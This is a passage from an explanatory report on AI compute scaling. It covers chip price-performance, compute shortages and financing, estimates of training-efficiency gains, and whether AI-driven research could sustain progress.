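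Their results for memory support Dettmers more strongly. Memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9.0% a year, and bandwidth per dollar, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, by 7.8%. At these rates, the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys doubles in two years, but the bandwidth it buys takes more than nine years to double. Large matrix multiplications partly avoid this problem, but real gains are still likely to be smaller than the gains in peak speed. The think tank IFP estimates that Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, offer about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance for training. On that estimate, Blackwell gives about 1.4 times as much training per dollar, compared with 1.9 times based on the peak speeds and prices of a GB200 and an H100 bought in the same quarter.

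NVIDIA's prices also include a large profit margin, which other suppliers can undercut. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, more than three times the GB200's score. Epoch AI's figure uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would get less for the money. Google itself gets the saving without any advance in physics.

The price-performance data end in December 2025, the month Dettmers published the essay. They can be used to test its claim about the past but not its forecast of one or two more years of scaling, which extends to December 2027 at the latest. Supply has kept growing since the essay was published. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPUs by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the average chip became about 20% more powerful in three months.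 Over a longer period, the concern about physics is reasonable, because transistors can't shrink forever and, as the magazine Asterisk explains, smaller transistors have driven much of the growth in GPU speed.

### Chips can improve while computing gets more expensive

GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The newsletter names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes, because both were buying computing power much faster than the industry could add it. Price-performance improving at 49% a year would take about eight months to offset a 30% price rise.

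This is the clearest evidence that computing became more expensive to obtain. The increase doesn't appear in the chip data because they cover earlier purchases. But a price rise caused by a shortage doesn't mean that computing costs more to produce. Prices can fall again when new data centers open, and until then high prices give suppliers a reason to build them.

How quickly a shortage can ease depends on chip output. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, the largest training run's share of the world's new computing power would double each year.

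A single training run still uses a small share of the world's AI computing supply. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 16 million H100s. If each of these H100-equivalents sustained 400 trillion operations a second, as Meta's H100s did when training Llama 3, together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Training Grok 4 took about 0.25% of that. Even if the share doubled every year, it would take more than eight years for a single run to use the whole supply.

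Developers will reach the limit earlier, because they also need chips for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their combined share starts at 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply.

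A limit on chip output slows growth in computing power but doesn't in itself raise the cost of making a chip. Prices rise only if buyers bid against one another for the available chips. A memory shortage, by contrast, directly raises the cost of each chip.

### Building time and run length

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. That period runs from the start of land clearing or construction, which shows up in satellite images and permits, until the site can draw a full gigawatt. But companies can build many sites at once.

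The two-year wait for a site to open adds little to the cost of computing. In Epoch AI's higher estimate, $14 billion of the $44 billion construction cost goes on things other than computing hardware. The servers can arrive near the end, so interest before opening builds up mainly on the $14 billion. If a company borrows that sum at 7.75% and spends it evenly over the two years, the interest comes to about $1.1 billion, or 2.5% of the total cost. The wait mainly slows the response to an unexpected rise in demand, so rental prices can stay high for longer.

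Existing sites could support much larger training runs. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. At the speed Meta achieved, it would need about ten days to do as much computing as Grok 4's training required.

Developers have also made training runs longer, by about 40% a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile at around nine months. A developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods, and may overtake a rival who began earlier. Suppose a run must finish on a certain date, and the developer fixes the chips and the training method on the day it starts. If progress makes each month of training more productive at a rate g, a run that lasts L years achieves an amount of useful computing proportional to

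L × e^(−gL)

The first factor, L, is the time spent training, and the second is what the developer loses by starting early. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best training time is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. It is shorter if methods improve faster. The result also assumes that developers can't switch to a better method during training.

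On current trends, the longest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Using more chips for a shorter time costs the same per operation as using fewer for longer, except that larger clusters have lower utilisation and developers need to find other work for the chips afterwards.

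### Who will pay for the chips?

Cloud companies have paid for much of the growth out of their own earnings. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, their spending grew by about 70% a year and their cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

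The five companies differ widely. Oracle was already spending more than it took in, while Microsoft wouldn't reach that point until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026. All five companies remained profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. But if the trends continue, their spending will be almost twice their cash flow two years after overtaking it, and outside investors will have to supply the difference.

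The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Bank of England estimates reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expected financing needs to grow further in 2027 and thought that AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, it called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread.

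In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had been more optimistic, based on how Anthropic financed its expansion. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion was for Google's TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which earns money from the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. A further $15.2 billion was for five data centers, with similar support from Google.

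The same arrangement supports both views. Lenders were willing to provide the money, so a lack of finance was not about to stop the largest developers. But they provided most of it because suppliers guaranteed their customers' debts. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, these guarantees could spread the stress to suppliers. Broadcom, for example, could lose sales and have to cover a customer's unpaid debts at the same time.

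Anthropic's loans also show how much financing can add to the cost of computing. The largest part of the debt with Broadcom's support carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5%. Part of the gap is because the lenders without that support are also repaid last. If a loan is repaid in equal annual payments over five years, each payment is about 8% higher at 8.5% interest than at 5.75%. Such an increase would make every operation more expensive, but one year of improvement in chips would more than offset it.

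A halt in lending would matter much more because growth in chip output depends on rising budgets. Capital spending grows by 70% a year and price-performance by 49%. Together, they imply that chip output grows about 2.5 times a year, which matches the observed rate. If spending stopped rising, chip output would grow by only 40% to 49% a year, even without shortages of manufacturing capacity or power.

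Keeping the leading developers' computing power growing fourfold a year would be far harder. Once they were using most of the world's supply, total AI capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to more than $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

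## How much do training efficiency improvements offset?

A developer can train a better model on a flat budget by using compute more efficiently. The training efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data cut the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the gains since some starting date. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much to match it.

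Estimates of the annual gain in training efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Simple accounting suggests that 41% to 68% of the growth in effective compute would continue if developers stopped raising their budgets. The real share is probably lower, because some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger runs.

### Three ways to save compute

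A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse expert model, or mixture of experts, contains many parallel blocks (the experts), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a token add to its training compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it needs a tenth of the operations per training token that a dense model of the same size would need.

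The efficiency gain is less than tenfold, though, because a dense model of that size would probably learn more from the same text. The fair comparison is with a dense model that reaches the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and settled on a gain of about twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two studies that found much larger gains, one of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

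Lower-precision arithmetic uses shorter numbers, so chips can do each operation faster, though the number of operations stays the same. Shorter numbers also cause larger rounding errors, so engineers have to work out which parts of the calculation can tolerate them. These gains are limited because a number can't be shorter than one bit, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

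Lower precision is also easy to count twice. If a developer buys chips that handle shorter numbers well and adapts its training to them, it gets more operations for its money. That improvement is already counted as growth in training compute, so adding it again as an efficiency gain would overstate progress. Byrnes suspects such double counting in an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency grows about fourfold a year. Amodei has a great deal of experience training language models, and Byrnes acknowledges that he has none.

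Better data lets a model learn more from each token. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer collections draw on much more of the web, and some use a trained classifier to select the most useful pages. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on a sentence-completion test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, compared with about 100 billion for the original. Part of that reduction came from less repetition rather than better text, because OpenAI had gone over a small dataset many times.

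In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI's Anson Ho (2026), reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT with only 3% of the compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it doesn't count the compute that went into BERT. Only developers who already have a larger model to learn from can get this gain, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders move ahead.

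### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to language models published between 2012 and 2023, allowing the efficiency of parameters and data to grow at a steady rate. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training and includes gains from better data.

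Estimates from small models with fixed data are lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses results from a public competition in which entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The results suggest that efficiency has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold when better data and better use of it are included. Since the competition began in 2024, nearly all the time saved has come from doing fewer operations, and other software improvements have contributed only about 10%. The competition's founder has acknowledged that some of the winning tricks may not work on larger models.

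Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one public recipe for building and training a model, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which depends on the text used to measure it. Newer data increased training efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes increased it 3.7-fold. The newest data and recipe together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

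The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough check on estimates of efficiency gains. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original training run in 2019, and Karpathy's *nanochat* project matched its performance for $73 seven years later, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5, and faster software 2.5. Data and learning methods together account for a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but the 600-fold total makes gains of 10-fold a year unlikely in the pre-training of small models.

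The highest estimates are for catching up to a level of capability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracks the least compute that any later model needed to reach that level. Across capability levels between 2023 and 2025, the median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

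In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho suggested that the guess might vary from day to day.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Data and model design in small runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 |
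| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Anson Ho | 10× (2–50×) | All training, as of early 2026 |
| Scher | 16–60× | Catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the three lowest exclude post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute. However, reasoning models also use more compute to answer, which a measure of training efficiency doesn't include.

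Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. A follower can distil a leader's model and copy methods that the leader had to discover. One critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. The critic thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low for catching up. The catch-up rate is the wrong one for a developer deciding whether to pay for the largest run yet.

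The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 20 days. Few models reach the higher level, so one or two of them can determine the whole trend. In an extreme example from Anson Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

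Estimates of training efficiency gains vary widely even with larger datasets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared models across many tests. Its main method gave a sixfold annual gain in training efficiency, but results for different model families ranged from twofold to 50-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions the eight-month halving time on statistical grounds. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good training methods at any given date. But developers differ, and they decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods use less data because they can still match their rivals, models trained on little data will look surprisingly good, and extra data will seem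 to matter less than it does. The analysis would then attribute improvement from larger datasets to the passage of time.

There is some evidence that this happened. Whitfill reports that experiments that hold the method fixed give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' analysis gives about 0.04. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress by dividing by their exponent, so their rate could be about nine times too high, or seven times if the correct exponent is Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. If progress were nine times slower, a halving every eight months would become a halving every six years.

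Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in other ways. The bias could also go the other way if developers with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and at 16.5% when they were paired with more.

*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, is misleading because most of these gains come from better data. Patel and Han's experiment supports this, at least for small models. Gundlach attributes more of the gains to how developers use data. On this view, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more cheaply by collecting more text of the same quality and not repeating it.

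Gains from data filtering may be smaller at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so every wasted token hurts their performance, but Patel and Han suggest that large models can train on low-quality text without much harm. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat many times. Tillman cites a study that found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

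### Do better methods change the exponent?

As noted earlier, Ord argues that efficiency gains lower the constant in a scaling law but leave its exponent alone. Suppose a new method always needs a third of the compute. It gets the result that the old method would get with 3C, so its loss is

L(C) = E + K·(3C)^(−κ) = E + (K·3^(−κ))·C^(−κ)

The constant K has shrunk, by about 10% if κ is 0.093, but κ itself is the same.

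Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real improvements behave this way. They started with a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the design behind today's language models. Then they replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had small effects. For example, a newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

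Multiplying the gains from four such components predicted a 3.4-fold total gain, but replacing all four at once made only a 1.3-fold difference. Replacing one part at a time exaggerates its contribution because the other parts don't fit the replacement. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

Training models of many sizes gave a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the version with older components. These improvements therefore behaved much as Ord describes.

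Modern Transformers have a higher scaling exponent than LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before 2017, so their loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of it, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 31,000 times the compute, compared with about 1,700 times for the modern Transformer.

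Two curves with different exponents move apart as compute grows. In the first version of the paper, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revised version gives 7.9 at 10¹⁵. The general formula is

efficiency gain ∝ C^(κ_T/κ_L − 1)

where κ_T is the Transformer's exponent and κ_L the LSTM's. With the revised values, the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. This makes the switch to Transformers a scale-dependent improvement.

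The paper identifies one other large improvement of this kind, which is to divide extra compute in a balanced way between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, with the amount of data growing only as compute to the power 0.27. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, the part of the loss due to limited data would then shrink as compute to the power −0.27 × 0.28, or about −0.076. With a balanced division, that part and the part due to limited model size both shrink as compute to the power −0.15, an exponent about twice as large.

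This correction hardly mattered in small runs. By the paper's formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In a run the size of Grok 4's, following the 2020 advice would take about 270 times as much compute as needed, if the formula still holds at that scale.

Ord is therefore right about most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not about the two largest. The steeper curves don't contradict his broader point about diminishing returns, and switching to Transformers steepened the curve only once.

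### Extrapolating to large runs

Extending the first version's curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold between older LSTMs and modern Transformers. Small improvements explain little of this gain, so the paper attributes most progress to the two scale-dependent changes. But Anson Ho describes the extrapolation as heroic. The experiments covered only 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷.

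The revised paper extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the largest training runs of 2023, and finds a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. It gives Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period as 22,000-fold. Better data, unmeasured improvements or errors in the exponents might explain the 6.5-fold difference.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also had limited computing power, and their final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference.

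The evidence that Transformers scale better is stronger than the evidence for the size of their advantage in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for Transformers. No one has published a comparable test at the scale of today's leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't settle the question either, because its data included too few suitable models of different sizes.

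A scale-dependent improvement also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger sparse Transformers without changing its method, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to dense Transformers, it stays constant at a factor of two, if the paper's estimate for sparse models is right.

### What would remain if spending stopped growing?

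Growth rates expressed in orders of magnitude can be added instead of multiplied. Spending on training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the price-performance of chips improves by 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Training efficiency adds another 0.20 if it improves 1.6-fold a year, 0.48 if it improves threefold (roughly Ho and colleagues' rate), and 1.0 if it improves tenfold.

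| Efficiency gain per year | Spending | Price-performance | Efficiency | Total growth | Share left with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 41% |
| 3× | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 55% |
| 10× | 0.54 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 68% |

Across the three rows, effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold, 4.5-fold and 15-fold a year on a flat budget, compared with about 8-fold, 16-fold and 52-fold if spending kept rising. Progress therefore wouldn't end just because spending stopped growing.

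Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that the length of task a model can complete grows roughly as compute to the power 0.454. If effective compute has the same effect, its cost must fall about 4.5-fold a year for task length to grow as fast as a budget that rises 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips reduce that cost by a factor of 1.49 a year, so better methods have to reduce it by a further factor of about three.

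Ho and colleagues' estimate is therefore almost exactly at break-even. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, each dollar would buy about 25% less task length than the year before. If it improved tenfold, each dollar would buy about 70% more. The break-even point depends on an exponent from two older model families, but this range shows that the return per dollar depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is right.

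Task length has recently grown about tenfold a year. With this exponent and fivefold growth in training compute, that pace would require efficiency gains of about 30-fold a year, which is within Anson Ho's range but well above the best guess. Models now reason for longer when they answer, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Why flat spending might leave less

The accounting assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if training runs grew more slowly. This doesn't hold for scale-dependent improvements, because part of their measured gain comes from using a known method in a larger run, and that part stops growing when compute stops growing.

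Using the first version's results, Tillman compares a total gain of 21,400-fold at the frontier with 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the rate of improvement is roughly half as high. Tillman spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months. Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, the period the paper studied, and gets about 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Much of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

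If half of the efficiency growth in the table depended on larger runs, the share that remains with flat spending would fall from 55% to 34% in the middle row and from 68% to 39% in the last row. The first row already comes from models of fixed size, so it doesn't need this correction. Halving may remove slightly too much, since cheaper chips would still let training compute grow by 49% a year on a flat budget.

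The share would be smaller still if efficiency growth were proportional to compute growth. Without rising budgets, compute growth would fall from 0.71 to 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Efficiency growth would slow by the same proportion, so 24% of total growth would remain in every row of the table.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which capability equals

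min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T instead raises capability to 400. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become.

They don't claim that AI works exactly like this, and they offer another explanation for the past pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as some academic groups already do. Past gains at fixed compute would then understate what is possible.

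Recent progress gives this reply some support. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising into mid-2026, although Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. The list may have missed larger runs, since companies don't always disclose their training compute. But Anson Ho had already noticed in February that capabilities were improving without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent methods did.

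## Are efficiency improvements themselves becoming harder to find?

Efficiency gains come from research, which may become more expensive as the easy discoveries run out. If each doubling of training efficiency takes far more research than the last, the rising cost of progress has only moved from training runs to research. Chipmakers have faced this problem since the 1970s. By 2014 they needed about 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the same rate, and they kept up that rate by increasing their research spending to match. The figures for AI research are far less certain, partly because AI now does some of the work.

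### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is for the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. The number of researchers is the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. This is how many researchers the money could have hired, even if the firms spent some of it on equipment.

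Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on which research is included. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned chips, and their estimates for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that figure reflects Intel's own growth. If the data omit firms that did research in the 1970s and later disappeared, the true fall is smaller.

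Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and that going from 32 million to 64 million unsurprisingly takes more researchers than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, remarking that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

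The same data look much better if we count doublings. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about 4 times and chip density about 21 times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort.

Chip factories also became more expensive. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. Transistor density doubled twice as often, so by this rule it grew as the square of the cost of a factory. The rule is only approximate, and density isn't the same as value, but density kept growing exponentially for decades despite rising costs on this scale.

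More research doesn't always keep growth steady, though. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the US economy rose 23-fold after the 1930s, yet growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell by more than 40%.

### How much efficiency does more research buy?

For AI, the corresponding measure is the returns to software research, usually written r. Epoch AI's Anson Ho defines it as the number of times training efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. If A is efficiency and R is cumulative research, then

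A ∝ R^r

By the same measure, Moore's law had an r of about 5, provided that chip research had grown at a similar rate before 1971. (Cumulative research then grows as fast as yearly research.)

If the amount of research done each year stays constant, efficiency gains slow down whatever the value of r. When r is 1, a team that has worked for ten years needs ten more to double efficiency and another twenty to double it again. The first of these doublings takes about four years if r is 2, and thirty if r is 0.5. The earlier estimates of what would remain if training budgets stopped growing therefore assume that research keeps growing.

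The table shows what different returns would mean. The third column assumes that research grows 3.5-fold a year, the same rate as spending on training runs. The last column assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Returns (r) | Research needed for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Efficiency gain per year if research grows 3.5-fold | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, if AI does the research |
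|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 1 | 2× | 3.5× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.4× | 12× | 0.7× |

The objection is right that each efficiency gain takes exponentially more research than the last. That alone doesn't eliminate the returns to scaling, because a developer that increases both its training and research budgets gets a larger run and a better method together.

By the earlier break-even calculation, task length keeps pace with training budgets if better methods raise efficiency about threefold a year. If research budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, r must be at least 0.9 for efficiency to rise that fast. If chips stopped improving, r would have to be at least 1.2 for task length to keep pace.

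### Why one is the threshold when AI does the research

Once AI systems do the research, improving efficiency also increases how much research they can do. Suppose that doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, by running either more AI researchers or better ones. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast, so it takes the same amount of time. Efficiency then keeps growing exponentially without any more chips.

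At an r of 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, but research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long and progress slows. At an r of 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, all the later ones would fit into the following two and a half years, which is the runaway growth in Ord's equation.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one, and Tadepalli's interval for efficiency extends well above and below it. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency has improved, because researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research, both on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.0 that assumes a threefold efficiency gain each year would rise to 2.1 if the gain were tenfold and fall to 0.4 if it were 1.6-fold.

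Ho notes that several estimates assume threefold gains, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too low. Ho's best guess is tenfold, and he expects the correction to raise the estimates several-fold. But on a logarithmic scale, going from threefold to tenfold gains roughly doubles the estimates, if the estimate of research growth stays the same.

A second correction lowers the estimates. According to Ho, some gains that existing models attribute to research may have come from using a few known methods in ever larger training runs. If half the measured gain came from larger runs, the corrected estimate of 2.1 would fall back to about 1.05.

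Ho considers runaway software progress less likely after weighing both corrections, but he doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

### Experiments that grow with the runs they serve

Researchers can't always tell from a small experiment whether a method will work in a large run. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can also miss methods that help larger models. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for later models.

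Suppose a convincing test of a new method takes 1% as much compute as the final run. A developer that uses as much compute for tests as for the run can do 100 tests. If the run grows fivefold a year and the compute for tests doesn't grow, the number of tests falls to 20 after one year and 4 after two. To keep running 100 tests, the developer has to increase its testing compute as fast as its training compute. Even then, cumulative research, counted in tests, grows by the same amount each year, so efficiency gains slow down.

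This is a more serious problem for scaling than the fall in research productivity at chipmakers, because more research money buys only larger tests. It would also limit what AI researchers could add, since a thousand of them might propose more ideas than ten but would compete for the same 100 tests.

There is little evidence for such a strict bottleneck. It consists mostly of researchers' experience, some small-scale experiments on how methods behave at different sizes, and models that assume the bottleneck. Efficiency has also kept improving as training runs have grown much larger, which suggests that developers learn a lot from tests much smaller than the final run.

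Ho suggests that researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding methods whose advantage grows so quickly with scale that a modest training run is enough to exploit it, or by finding many small improvements that work at every scale. Ho doubts that either is easy, since people would probably have found them already, though very capable AI researchers might do better. Better data may be more promising. Building better tasks for reinforcement learning might improve a model a great deal without a larger training run, but Ho leaves open whether such gains also depend on scale.

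The bottleneck would also ease if training runs stopped growing. A test would then need the same compute every year, so a fixed research budget would pay for more tests as chips got cheaper.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

If compute for experiments is scarce, a researcher who learns more from each experiment is worth as much as extra chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental research taste, on eight AI research problems, including choosing pre-training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

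The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. This separated judgment from programming skill. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 GPU and five days in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions but without AI help in designing experiments. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

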